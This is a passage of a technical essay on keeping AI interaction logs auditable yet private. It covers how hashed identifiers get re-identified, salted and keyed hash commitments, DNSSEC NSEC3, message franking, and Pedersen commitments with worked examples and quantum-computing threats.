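The passengers are the clearest example, since the data contained no passenger identifiers, hashed or otherwise. Journalists found photographs of celebrities getting into taxis with the medallion number visible, looked up the trips and reported what the celebrities had tipped. The plain hash made this easy, because anyone could hash the medallion number from the photograph. But if the photographer also knew the place and the minute, those might have been enough to identify the trip without the medallion number. MetaFilter also describes a later essay that used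 the same data to track individual passengers.

Reardon and colleagues recall an older case that did not involve hashing. In 2006 AOL released a large set of its users' web searches after replacing each username with an arbitrary number. People could still identify many of the users. Some had searched for their own names. Others had made searches that revealed little individually but together pointed to one person, and the number showed which searches came from the same user.

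Reardon and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's estimate that date of birth, postcode and gender together single out 87% of the US population. The brokers' data was even more identifying, because each hashed email address came with other identifiers, such as IP addresses and phone advertising identifiers. A company that already knew who owned a phone could have used the phone's advertising identifier to find the owner's records without reversing the hashes.

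The AEPD and EDPS also identify some less obvious sources of information. A hash's position in a table can link it to the entries before and after it. The date it was added can link it to entries from the same date in other tables, as can system log files. Both bodies advise organisations to assess all of this before deciding how well a hash protects people.

An AI log has both problems. A salt or a key can stop someone from testing guesses at the user identifier, but anyone can still read the time field. If the new employer in the running example knows that the employee was using the chatbot at 14:03 on 1 December, and the log shows one record for that minute, the employer has found the employee's record without guessing the identifier. The employer still can't read the prompt, but it can read any other field the operator left visible, such as one recording a refusal.

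The AOL case is especially relevant to opened prompts, because an auditor who receives fifty prompts from one user under a random pseudonym may well be able to work out who wrote them.

### Which fields of an AI record resemble these identifiers

The user identifier resembles them most, since its eight digits allow only about a fifth as many values as there are German mobile numbers. Even nine digits would be too few. In 2012 Ed Felten, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that hashing every possible nine-digit Social Security number would take "less time than it takes you to get a cup of coffee", as Acar and colleagues recount. If an operator identifies its users by phone number or email address, the results above apply directly. FTC staff have also listed IP addresses among the common identifiers whose hashes people can reverse.

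The time, the safeguard settings and the refusal flag have even fewer possible values, and recovering a hashed filter threshold would be too trivial to publish.

Some fields in agents' logs, such as the name in a sanctions check, are more like email addresses. The name could be almost anything, but lists of real names are easy to get, and a bank's customer list would be a very short one to work through.

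Some prompts and outputs are easier to recover from a hash than others. The brokers' email addresses were recoverable because most of them already existed elsewhere and many of the rest followed a familiar pattern. A stock refusal or a widely copied prompt template also exists elsewhere, so it can be recovered however long it is. The AEPD and EDPS cite a count of 130 million published books to show that two books are very unlikely to share a hash. With that many books, someone who had a complete digital library could identify any of them from its hash, even one as long as *Don Quixote*, in about as many guesses as an eight-digit user identifier requires.

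An attacker's list of candidate inputs to hash would not include a long prompt written for one conversation or four paragraphs of new prose from a model. The longest items anyone recovered in these cases were email addresses, so the cases are strong evidence against hashing user identifiers but no evidence that someone could recover long free text from its hash.

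## Salted and keyed hashes

The taxi, phone and email hashes were all open to guessing because anyone could compute the hash of a guess and compare it. An operator can prevent this by hashing the data together with a secret, either a random salt or a key. As long as the salt or key stays secret, guessing fails even for a refusal flag, which has only two possible values. But nobody else can check the commitment until the operator gives them what they need to check it.

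### A salted commitment, part by part

Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes a public register in which organisations describe the AI systems they run. The proposal is an individual's Internet-Draft from August 2026, without IETF endorsement. Reilly excludes logs of individual requests from the register, but the method for committing to a field would work on any record. For a field with name *n* and value *v*, the operator picks a random salt *s* and computes

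*c* = H(*n* || 0x00 || *s* || 0x00 || *v*).

H is SHA-256 by default, || joins strings end to end, and 0x00 is a zero byte. For the filter threshold in the example record, the operator would hash the field's name, a zero byte, the salt, another zero byte and "0.80". It would publish the result, *c*, and keep the salt and the value under access control. To open the field, it would give an auditor the name, salt and value, and the auditor would repeat the hash.

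A salt hides a field's value even if the field has few possible values. Reilly requires at least 128 random bits, so someone who suspects that the threshold is 0.80 would have to try that value with each of 2^128 possible salts, about 3.4 × 10^38. That is roughly 3 × 10^27 times the 118 billion mobile numbers that researchers could search in minutes.

Reilly also forbids using a salt twice. If the operator used one salt for a whole record, an auditor who received the threshold would also have the prompt's salt and could start guessing the prompt. If it used one salt per user, a user's identifier would have the same hash in every record, and outsiders could link that user's records.

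Including the field name in the hash stops the operator from passing off one field as another. Suppose the example record also had a field for whether a person had reviewed the conversation. If the hash left out the names, the operator could present its commitment to "No" for the refusal flag as a commitment to "No" for the review field.

The zero bytes mark where each part ends. Without the second one, a salt ending in the character "1" followed by the value "5" would give the same input as a salt one byte shorter followed by "15". The operator would then have two valid openings, and the commitment would not be binding. But a random salt can contain a zero byte, so the separators identify the boundary reliably only if the checker knows the salt's length. Reilly sets only a minimum length, so an implementation would need to specify an exact length.

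The value also has to be canonical, meaning that everyone writes it as the same bytes. A threshold could be written as 0.8 or 0.80, and Unicode has two ways of encoding many accented letters. Reilly's formula takes a "canonical value" but gives no rule for producing one. If the operator's logging software wrote 0.80 and its disclosure software exported 0.8, the check would fail, and the auditor couldn't tell a formatting bug from tampering. A dishonest operator could also alter a value and blame the mismatch on formatting.

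### Why a public salt is not enough

Salts are best known from password storage, where they usually aren't secret. A website stores each user's salt next to the hash of their password. Someone who steals these records can't use a table of hashes prepared in advance, because they would need a new table for every salt. But they can still read one user's salt and test likely passwords against that user's hash.

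Public salts in an AI log would work the same way. They would hide which records share a prompt and force a guesser to attack each record separately. But the new employer could still test one question against one record by adding the published salt to the guess before hashing it.

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, has used public salts on a large scale. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets a server prove that a name doesn't exist. In the original method, NSEC, the server returns a signed record of the two existing names on either side of the missing one. Anyone who asks for enough missing names can copy the whole list of names. Wander, Schwittmann and colleagues (2014), in *GPU-based NSEC3 Hash Breaking*, quote the registry for .uk calling this "a show-stopper", and the registry for .de saying it conflicted with German data protection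 law.

A later method, NSEC3, returns hashes of the two neighbouring names. Each zone, such as the set of names directly under .de, publishes one salt for all its names. In May 2014 the salt for .de was ba5eba11 and the salt for .eu was 5ca1ab1e. These were presumably not chosen at random, but this did no harm because an attacker could read any salt the zone published.

Wander and colleagues used graphics cards to recover 64% of the DNSSEC names under .com in four and a half days, but .com had no salt, so we can't learn much about salts from that result. Wander (2017), in *Measurement Survey of Server-Side DNSSEC Adoption*, later collected 5.7 million hashes of signed domains from across the system and recovered 78.9% of them in about two weeks with seven graphics cards. The rate was 75% for .com, compared with 78% for .nl and 91% for .eu, both of which had used salts in the 2014 survey.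 A few zones had much lower rates, such as 39% for .jp, which Wander attributes to the list of candidate names suiting them less well.

*Guidance for NSEC3 Parameter Settings*, an IETF best current practice by Hardaker and Dukhovni, tells operators not to use a salt, because a constant salt "does not change the cost of the attack". A salt also isn't needed to stop prepared tables from working across zones, because each hash already covers the full name, including the zone.

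They acknowledge that a salt could help if it changed while the attacker was still collecting hashes. Wander found one such case in the zone .by, which changed its salt every ten minutes. A crawler that sent one query at a time, to avoid burdening the servers, couldn't finish before the salt changed. An operator of an AI log can't change the salt this way, because a commitment has to stay the same after publication.

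Domain operators have been slow to follow the advice to drop the salt. Nosyk, Duda and Korczyński (2024) examined 15.5 million domains that use NSEC3 and found that only 8.6% had done so.

### Slow hashes

NSEC3 also lets a zone operator repeat the hash a chosen number of times, so that each guess takes longer. Password systems use deliberately slow hash functions for the same reason.

In DNS the extra rounds did little to hide names. Wander recovered 80% of the names under .mx, which used 100 extra rounds, and 96% under .la, which used 150. The rounds also slowed the honest servers. Hardaker and Dukhovni report that a server with 150 extra rounds could answer only 38% as many queries per second as one with none, and they require zero extra rounds. Wander and colleagues had already concluded that strengthening the hash favours attackers, because the work needed for an attack rises no faster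 than the server's own work.

The best password-hashing functions also use a lot of memory, which makes graphics cards less effective, so the NSEC3 results understate what a well-chosen slow hash can do. But a slow hash only multiplies the guesser's work by a fixed factor. However slow each hash is, a guesser needs at most two for the refusal flag and 101 for the threshold, and the employer with one suspected account number needs one.

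A slow hash adds no useful protection while a 128-bit salt stays secret. If the salts leak, it slows guessing, which helps mainly for fields with many plausible values, such as the user identifier when the guesser has nobody particular in mind. To get that protection, the operator would have to compute the slow hash for every field of every interaction.

### Separate salts or one key

An operator could publish the HMAC of each value under one secret key for the whole log, instead of using a fresh salt for each field. It could also derive each salt from a master key by applying a keyed function to the record's number and the field's name.

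| | Fresh salt for each field | One HMAC key | Salts derived from a master key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must keep secret | Every salt | One key | One key |
| What an auditor needs to check one field | That field's value and salt | The value and the key to the whole log | That field's value and salt |
| What a leak exposes to guessing | The fields whose salts leaked | Every field in the log | Every field if the master key leaks, one field if a derived salt leaks |
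| Whether equal values match | No | Yes | No |

The single HMAC key is convenient inside a company but awkward for outside checks. An auditor who receives the key to check one threshold can also test guesses against every prompt in the log. If the operator withholds the key and runs the check itself, the auditor has to trust the operator.

If a keyed hash always uses the same key, equal values still produce equal hashes, so outsiders can link a user's records just as they can with plain hashes. Matches can also reveal values without guessing. If the service refuses one request in fifty, anyone can see that the rarer of the two hashes in the refusal column means "yes". This scheme therefore fails the hiding test once a reader can see more than one record. Including the field name in the hash, as Reilly does, would only stop values from matching across fields.

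Fresh salts avoid all this and take up little space. Seven 16-byte salts add 112 bytes to the example record. Keeping billions of salts both secret and retrievable for years is harder.

Derived salts make that easier, because the operator can recompute any salt from one well-guarded master key. An auditor still receives only the salt for the field in question, which reveals neither the master key nor any other salt. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives a random-looking value in this way for each decision that an AI agent makes about its long-term memory, using a secret key and the context of the decision. The context is very unlikely to repeat, because it includes the position in the dialogue and the previous commitment.

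The drawback is that everything depends on one key. If it leaks, every guessable field in the log is exposed, and if the operator loses it without having stored the salts, nobody can open the commitments. The operator can also recompute a deleted salt, which matters when it must erase someone's data.

### What salted SHA-256 guarantees

A salted SHA-256 commitment is binding as long as nobody can find collisions and the encoding is unambiguous. Collision resistance does not guarantee that the commitment is also hiding. Halevi and Micali explain in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* (1996) that a hash function could resist collisions and still leak some bits of its input. For example, a contrived function could resist collisions while copying the last byte of its input into its output, but it would be unsuitable for commitments because it would reveal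 that byte.

Reilly's formula therefore hides the committed value only under the further assumption that SHA-256 reveals nothing useful about a value hashed with an unknown random salt. Cryptographers commonly make such assumptions about SHA-256, but these assumptions are stronger than collision resistance.

The hiding is also only computational. A reader with unlimited computing power could hash "yes" and "no" with all 2^128 salts. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the chance that both values have a salt that produces the published commitment is about 1 in 2^128, so the reader would almost certainly learn the refusal flag.

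A longer salt would leave many matches for both values, but that still wouldn't amount to a proof. Halevi and Micali point out that an unlimited reader could count how many random strings lead from each message to the published hash and bet on the message with more. They give a construction that defeats this reader using only the assumption that collisions are infeasible to find. It works with a hash function whose output is *k* bits long:

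1. Hash the message *M* to get a short string *m*.
2. Pick a random string *x*, about six times as long as *m*.
3. Pick a random function *h* from a particular family, subject to the condition that *h*(*x*) = *m*.
4. Publish the hash of *x*, together with a description of *h*.

To open the commitment, the sender reveals *M* and *x*. The receiver checks that *x* has the published hash and that *h*(*x*) equals the hash of *M*.

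The family in step 3 is called universal, meaning that for any two different inputs, a random member gives outputs that are uniformly distributed and independent of each other. A simple example is *h*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*, where *A* is a random matrix of zeros and ones and *b* is a random string.

The construction hides *M* because *x* is much longer than its hash, so a huge number of strings *x* fit the published hash. *h* spreads these strings almost evenly across the possible values of *m*, so the published values have almost the same distribution whatever the message was. The total difference between the distributions for any two messages shrinks in proportion to 2^−*k*. This property is called statistical hiding, and it is slightly weaker than perfect hiding.

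The commitment is binding because a cheating sender would have to find a collision. To open it to another message with a different *x*, the sender needs two strings that both have the published hash. With the same *x*, *h*(*x*) is fixed, so the sender needs two messages that both hash to *m*.

The main drawback is size. With a 256-bit hash and the most compact family in the paper, the commitment takes about 290 bytes, compared with 32 for a salted hash. The extra space may be justified for a prompt about an HIV diagnosis but is hard to justify for a policy version. Pedersen commitments use algebra to get perfect hiding instead.

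This choice matters more for records that must be kept a long time. Reilly notes that they often have to last ten years or more, long enough for a hash function to weaken. The draft uses a bridging record to link the last state of the register under the old function to the first state under the new one, with a signature over both. The operator then has this record timestamped and archived under both functions. If the operator migrates before the old function fails, this preserves the evidence that older entries haven't changed. But if someone found a way to learn salted values from their SHA-256 hashes, every copy of an old commitment would be exposed, and neither the bridging record nor a new register could restore secrecy. Collisions alone wouldn't expose these values, because they threaten binding but don't reveal inputs.

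### Lost and withheld salts

When salts are secret, no one can check a record without the operator's help, not even a user who saved the whole conversation. An operator that doesn't want to open a record can claim to have lost the salt, and an auditor can't tell from the commitment whether the claim is true. The commitment still prevents the operator from substituting another value. But to deter withholding, a contract, regulator or court has to attach consequences to a missing salt, whatever the excuse.

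Someone other than the operator can hold the salt. In encrypted messaging, Facebook gave the equivalent of a salt to the message's recipient, the person most likely to need it to report abuse.

### Message franking

In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company that runs the service can't read the messages. If someone reports an abusive message, the company needs to know that the sender really sent it and that the recipient didn't make it up. Facebook's solution, message franking, is a system of commitments to private messages that stay hidden unless the recipient reports them. It works roughly like this:

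1. The sender's app picks a fresh random key and computes the HMAC of the message with it.
2. The app encrypts the message and the key for the recipient, and sends the result to Facebook along with the HMAC value.
3. Facebook, which can read neither the message nor the key, adds its own tag to the HMAC value and forwards everything.
4. The recipient's app decrypts the message, recomputes the HMAC and rejects the message if the values differ.
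5. To report the message, the recipient gives Facebook the message, the key, the HMAC value and the tag. Facebook checks the HMAC and its own tag.

The HMAC value is the commitment, and the one-time key acts as a salt. Unless someone reports the message, Facebook can't test guesses about it, even if it is just "yes".

*Fast Message Franking*, by Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, reports that Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart gave the first formal treatment of this system and proved that Facebook's main scheme was secure. They required receiver binding, which prevents a recipient from reporting a message nobody sent, and sender binding, which prevents a sender from getting a message accepted that can't be reported.

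Dodis and colleagues then found that Facebook's handling of images and videos failed the second requirement. Facebook encrypted attachments with AES-GCM, a fast and widely used method that doesn't bind the sender to a single original file. A malicious sender could make one encrypted file that decrypted to an abusive image with one key and a harmless image with another, then send it twice, once with each key. Facebook's software treated the two as duplicates, so its abuse report contained only the harmless image. The researchers told Facebook, which changed its servers to compare attachments more carefully and paid them a bounty.

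This is a warning for anyone who keeps encrypted AI records. Facebook's system did include a SHA-256 hash of the encrypted file, and the hash matched both times because the file was the same. An operator that publishes hashes of encrypted prompts and hands over a key later may also have committed to the encrypted data without committing to one text. To commit to one text, the operator has to hash the text itself or use encryption that commits to it. Dodis and colleagues built such an encryption method, which encrypts and commits with a single pass of SHA-256 over the message. They also found that schemes like theirs have receiver binding only if nobody can find two different pairs of key and message that give the same tag. HMAC with SHA-256 is believed to meet that condition, but not every keyed function does.

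*SoK* (2023), a survey of content moderation in encrypted services, explains that franking also prevents senders from denying their messages to the moderator, though they can still deny them to outsiders who don't know the moderator's key. The earlier systems covered only single messages. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) extends the idea to conversations, because moderators usually need the surrounding messages, including those the reporter sent. Reviewing a complaint about a chatbot also requires this context, since an answer can be hard to judge without its prompt.

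The comparison with AI records is limited because Facebook relays messages between two other people and only has to convince itself that a report is genuine. An AI operator is one side of the conversation, so a tag that only the operator can check wouldn't convince anyone else. The operator has to put its commitment somewhere it can't later change it. But a chatbot user who received the salt with each answer could, like the recipient of a franked message, prove what the chatbot said without asking the operator for anything.

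### Whether to commit to prompts at all

Reilly's draft has an absolute rule that keeps prompts, outputs and samples of either out of the register, whether "in the clear or by commitment". Another absolute rule bars direct identifiers of people in the same way, because "a committed identifier is an oracle for anyone holding a candidate value". Anyone with a name in mind could test it against the commitment. The draft gives no separate reason for the rule on prompts, but the same worry presumably applies.

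That reason holds for plain hashes, but not for Reilly's own formula while the salt stays secret. Even if the employer had the commitment and knew the exact wording of the HIV question, it could not check whether they matched. Reilly accepts this elsewhere in the draft, writing that an adversary with no salt "cannot enumerate at all".

So the rule guards mainly against mistakes, such as an operator reusing salts, generating them badly or letting someone steal them. Reilly wants the register to be safe to publish, copy and archive for decades, and nobody can recall a published commitment after such a mistake. A flat ban is therefore a reasonable precaution, particularly because prompts aren't needed in an inventory of AI systems.

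Salting can't address a stronger argument for the ban. If a thief steals the conversation and its salt from the operator and posts both, anyone can use the published commitment to confirm that the conversation is genuine. Without the commitment, the employee could claim it was fake. Franking also causes this loss of deniability, but on a smaller scale, because only Facebook can check its tags, while anyone can check a public commitment. Auditors rely on the same ability to confirm that a conversation is genuine, so a designer can't take it away from thieves without also taking it away from auditors.

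The ban would also defeat the purpose of a log of interactions. If OpenAI had committed only to facts about its systems, those commitments couldn't help settle whether it replaced conversations in the sample it gave the news publishers.

Two other recent designs do commit to what passes through an AI system. MemMark, by Zhang and colleagues, is for agents that store facts about their users, such as a preference for oat milk. It lets the agent's owner show later which system wrote a memory. When the agent stores a fact, MemMark hashes together the context, the options the agent considered and their probabilities, the option it chose, some hidden identifying bits and a random-looking value derived from a secret key. Someone who sees only the commitment can't guess the memory without that value.

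MemMark avoids losing openings by storing the data for checking each commitment next to the memory itself. In tests, a verifier with the secret key recovered the full 40-bit identifying mark from the memory alone, with no surviving logs. Storing them together does little extra harm to secrecy, because anyone who obtains the checking data has usually obtained the memory too. Zhang and colleagues warn that verification becomes unreliable if the keys leak or if different systems write the same data in different formats.

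*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that sits between AI agents and their tools and logs whether it allowed each action. The log replaces sensitive details of an action, such as a customer's name, with hash commitments and leaves the rest readable. Racioppi presents this as a way to disclose the details later without keeping personal data in bulk. The system is still under construction and has no test results.

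The description of Mandato's log mentions no salt. If the hashes are plain, anyone who can read the log could check whether an action concerned a particular customer, as with the sanctions check in Sharif's draft. Secret salts would prevent that, but somebody would have to keep each salt and the customer's name, because a hash can be used to check a name but not to recover it.

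## Pedersen commitments

Pedersen commitments use algebra instead of a hash. They hide a refusal flag even from a reader with unlimited computing power, whereas a salted hash hides it only as well as SHA-256 does. An auditor can also count the refusals in a log by adding up the hidden values without opening them. With salted hashes, the auditor has to open every one. However, Pedersen commitments stop binding the operator once someone builds a large enough quantum computer.

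### The scheme

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) presents the scheme as a variant of an earlier one. Pedersen's scheme works in a group of prime order *q*, which here is a set of *q* numbers in which multiplying any two gives another number in the set. Everyone uses the same two members of the group, *g* and *h*. Nobody is allowed to know the discrete logarithm of *h* to base *g*, which is the exponent *x* for which *g*^*x* = *h*.

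To commit to a number *m* from 0 to *q* − 1, the operator picks a random *r* from the same range and publishes

*C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*.

The random *r* does the job of a salt, and the operator opens the commitment by revealing *m* and *r*.

Pedersen's group consists of whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*, where only the remainder after division by *p* counts. Newer systems mostly use points on an elliptic curve, which have the same algebra and are smaller. On a 256-bit curve, a commitment is about 33 bytes, one more than a SHA-256 hash.

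### A refusal flag modulo 23

As a small example, let *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. The powers of 2 modulo 23 take 11 different values before repeating, and the powers of 3 take the same 11 values in a different order. So *q* = 11, and exponents wrap around at 11.

Suppose the operator commits to a refusal, *m* = 1, with *r* = 5. It calculates 2 × 3^5 = 486, which leaves a remainder of 3, and publishes *C* = 3. These are all the commitments it could have made to a refusal flag:

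| *r* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refused (*m* = 0) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Refused (*m* = 1) | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 |

A reader who sees *C* = 3 finds it in both rows, as a refusal with *r* = 5 and as a non-refusal with *r* = 1. Every other commitment also appears exactly once in each row, so the reader can't tell what the flag is even with the whole table.

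The same table would let the operator cheat. After committing to a refusal, it could look up *r* = 1 and open the commitment as "not refused". To prevent this, real groups have about 2^256 members, too many for anyone to write out the table. Even the best known method for finding a discrete logarithm on a well-chosen curve with ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps.

### Why hiding is perfect and binding is not

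The proof of hiding generalises the table. Because *q* is prime and *h* isn't 1, *h*^*r* takes each value in the group exactly once as *r* runs from 0 to *q* − 1. For any fixed *m*, multiplying by *g*^*m* only reorders those values. A random *r* therefore makes every *C* equally likely, whatever *m* is, so the commitment is perfectly hiding.

For binding, suppose the operator has found two openings of the same *C*, one with *m* and *r* and another with a different message *m*′ and *r*′. Then

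*g*^*m* × *h*^*r* = *g*^*m*′ × *h*^*r*′, so *g*^(*m* − *m*′) = *h*^(*r*′ − *r*).

The two random values must differ, since otherwise the right side would be 1 and the left side would not. Division modulo a prime always works for numbers other than 0, so the operator can divide by *r*′ − *r* to get

*h* = *g*^((*m* − *m*′)/(*r*′ − *r*)).

That exponent is the discrete logarithm that nobody should know. In the example it is (1 − 0)/(1 − 5), which is 8 modulo 11, and 2^8 = 256 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. Anyone who can open one commitment in two ways can therefore solve the discrete logarithm problem for *g* and *h*, so breaking the binding property is as hard as solving that problem.

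### Counting refusals without opening records

Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. Suppose two records each contain a refusal, committed as the value 1, with *r* = 5 for one and *r* = 2 for the other. The commitments are 3 and 18. Their product is 54, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and 8 is a commitment to 1 + 1 = 2 with *r* = 5 + 2 = 7.

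An auditor could use this to check a published refusal count. Say the operator claims to have refused 20,000 of a million requests in December. The auditor multiplies the million published commitments together, and the operator reveals only the total, 20,000, and the sum of all the random values. If these two numbers open the product, the total matches the committed flags.

The auditor learns nothing else about any flag, because every set of a million flags with that total fits the published values equally well. But a few totals reveal individual flags. A total of zero shows that the operator refused nobody, and an auditor who gets totals for 1,000 records and then for 999 of them can subtract to find the remaining flag, so the operator has to keep track of which totals it has released.

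Pedersen also shows that raising a commitment to a power *a* multiplies the hidden value by *a*. The auditor can use this to compute weighted totals, for instance to correct for a sample with too many requests of one kind. But multiplying commitments doesn't multiply their hidden values. If both the flag and the filter threshold are hidden, the auditor can't count refusals at thresholds below 0.70 this way and would need a more general zero-knowledge proof.

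### Proving that a flag is 0 or 1

The total is reliable only if every flag is 0 or 1. Exponents wrap around, so in the small group a flag of 10 acts as −1. If the operator adds a third record with *m* = 10 and *r* = 4, its commitment is 6. The product 3 × 18 × 6 = 324 leaves a remainder of 2, which opens as a total of 1 with *r* = 0. The auditor would count one refusal when there were two. Opening the third record would reveal the invalid flag, but the auditor is using totals to avoid opening records.

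To rule this out, the operator attaches a proof to each flag. If the flag is 0, then *C* = *h*^*r*. If it is 1, then *C*/*g* = *h*^*r*. So the operator has to show that it can write either *C* or *C*/*g* as a power of *h*, without showing which. For a single number *D* = *h*^*r*, it can prove that it knows the exponent like this:

1. The operator picks a random *k* and sends *A* = *h*^*k*.
2. The auditor replies with a random number *e*.
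3. The operator sends *z* = *k* + *e* × *r*.
4. The auditor checks that *h*^*z* = *A* × *D*^*e*.

The auditor can't work out *r* from *z* because *k* is random and secret. An operator that doesn't know *r* could pass if it guessed *e* in advance, by picking *z* first and calculating *A* to match.

The flag proof uses that loophole. The operator runs two copies in parallel, one for *C* and one for *C*/*g*. The auditor sends a single *e*, and the operator splits it into two numbers that add up to *e*, one for each copy. The operator can choose one of these numbers beforehand and fake that copy. The other number then depends on the auditor's *e*, so the operator has to know the exponent for that copy. Both copies look the same to the auditor, who learns only that the flag is 0 or 1. An operator that had committed to 10 would know neither exponent, unless it also knew the logarithm of *h*.

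Larger fields need a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. Suppose the log stores the threshold 0.80 as the whole number 80. The operator writes 80 in binary as 1010000, commits to each of the seven digits and proves that each is 0 or 1. The auditor combines the seven commitments, weighted by 64, 32, 16 and so on, and checks that the result equals the commitment to the threshold. This limits the threshold to between 0 and 127. A second range proof, for 100 minus the threshold, excludes values above 100. Anyone can calculate the commitment to that difference as *g*^100/*C*.

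eid-privacy's *Ped91 Commitments* lists Bulletproofs among the systems built on Pedersen's scheme. Bulletproofs can prove the same kind of statement with much less data, since the proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits.

### Prompts and other text

A Pedersen commitment takes a number smaller than *q*, so the operator has to hash a prompt first and commit to the hash. Adding these commitments together is useless, because the sum of two hashes is meaningless. Hashing also adds a second security assumption, because the operator could open the commitment to a different prompt if it found either a hash collision or the logarithm of *h*.

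The commitment is still perfectly hiding. The new employer who suspects the exact wording of the HIV question can hash it to get a candidate for *m*, but the hash of any question fits the published commitment for some *r*, so the employer can't use the commitment to confirm the guess. No future computer will change this, which is one reason European data protection authorities prefer perfectly hiding schemes.

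The algebra's one remaining use for text is proving that two commitments contain the same value. Pedersen points out that the operator can do this by revealing only the difference between their random values. In the small example, that difference is 5 − 2 = 3. The auditor multiplies 18 by 3^3 and gets 3, the other commitment, which proves that the two records hold the same flag without revealing it. An operator could use the same method to prove that its system prompt stayed the same throughout December while keeping the wording secret. Pedersen did not see an efficient way to prove that two commitments hold different values.

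### Giving others a share of the opening

An operator can claim to have lost the random value for an awkward record, just as it can claim to have lost a salt. Pedersen's paper, which is mainly about secret sharing, describes a remedy. The committer splits the opening among several people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, but fewer than *k* learn nothing about the secret. Each person can check that their share is genuine without talking to the others.

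Suppose any two of three outside trustees should be able to open the refusal flag with *m* = 1 and *r* = 5. The operator picks two more random numbers, say 2 and 4, and publishes a commitment to them, which is 2^2 × 3^4 = 2 modulo 23. It then privately sends each trustee two numbers, calculated modulo 11:

| Trustee | 1 + 2 × trustee number | 5 + 4 × trustee number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
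| 3 | 7 | 6 |

The second trustee checks the share by calculating 2^5 × 3^2, which leaves a remainder of 12. The published commitments give the same number, since 3 × 2^2 = 12. A single share is consistent with either possible flag, but two shares determine the straight lines that the numbers lie on, which start at 1 and 5. For larger groups of trustees, the scheme uses curves of higher degree instead of straight lines.

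This would work well for flags and thresholds. For a prompt, the trustees could recover only the hash and the random value, so someone would still have to keep the text.

### Bad choices of *g*, *h* and *r*

Anyone who knows the logarithm of *h* to base *g* can open their own commitments to any value. An operator that chose *x* and set *h* = *g*^*x* could therefore change what it had committed to, and nobody could detect this from the log. In the small group, *x* = 8. To change a commitment with *m* = 1 and *r* = 5 into a non-refusal (*m* = 0), the operator adds 1/8, which is 7 modulo 11, to *r* and gets *r* = 1.

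So the operator must not choose *h* alone. Pedersen suggests that a trusted centre pick *g* and *h*, or that the participants generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol. A common approach today is to derive them from public data by a fixed procedure, so that nobody can choose values whose relation they already know. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, call these "Nothing Up My Sleeve" methods.

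Letting the auditor choose *h* is also a poor idea. An auditor who knew *x* still couldn't read an unopened commitment, but after seeing one opening could make up another, and a court couldn't tell which one came from the operator. The operator would also need to check that *h* isn't 1, because if it were, *r* would have no effect.

Commitments can also reveal information about the records if the random values are reused or predictable. If the operator uses *r* = 5 for two records, one with a refusal and one without, the commitments are 3 and 13. Dividing the first by the second cancels *h*^*r* and leaves 2, which is *g*^1, so anyone can conclude that the first flag is 1 and the second is 0. If *r* is predictable, perhaps because the software calculates it from the time of the record, a reader can divide out *h*^*r* and test guesses at *m* as easily as with a plain hash.

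If the operator derives the random values from one master key, as operators can do with salts, the commitments hide the data only computationally, because a reader with unlimited computing power could try every master key. The same is true of any software that stretches a short random seed into many values. To get the perfect hiding in the proof, the operator has to draw and store about 32 truly random bytes for every field.

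### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that finds discrete logarithms quickly. A quantum computer large enough to run it on a 256-bit curve could find the logarithm of *h*, which would break binding. Hiding would still hold, because it doesn't depend on any limit on an attacker's computing power, classical or quantum.

Babbush and colleagues stress that *g* and *h* are fixed for the whole system, so an attacker needs only one quantum computation. Anyone who obtained the result could then use it on an ordinary computer. They call this an on-setup attack. A slow quantum computer would be enough because the attack has no deadline, unlike stealing a bitcoin payment, which must happen before the network confirms it.

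Estimates of the size of the quantum computer required fell sharply in 2026. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated that it would need under half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier work. (Physical qubits are error-prone, and a machine needs many of them for each reliable qubit.) Three other groups have since published estimates for different hardware: Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*; Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*; and Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*.

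| Estimate for a 256-bit curve | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March | Superconducting circuits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March | Neutral atoms | 10,000 to 26,000 | 10 days at best, up to about 100 times longer |
| Häner and colleagues, September | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days, with a 63% chance of success |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October | Superconducting cat qubits | 29,588 | About an hour |

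These calculations are for machines that don't exist. Cain and colleagues wrote in March that the most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred qubits. The October figure relies on cat qubits, which are designed to make one of the two main kinds of error very rare. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that these errors practically never happen, and even their easiest benchmark needs qubits that go about two months between such errors, far longer than any measured so far.

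But the estimates keep falling. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuit to avoid helping attackers, but published its SHA-256 hash and a zero-knowledge proof that it works. Within months, more than a hundred people and their AI agents had competed in public to improve the step that uses the most resources. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest more than halved Google's figure for that step, measured as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates of the main type. The comparison is rough because the two circuits do slightly different jobs. The paper also cites a forecast that a machine able to break a 256-bit curve will arrive between 2027 and 2033.

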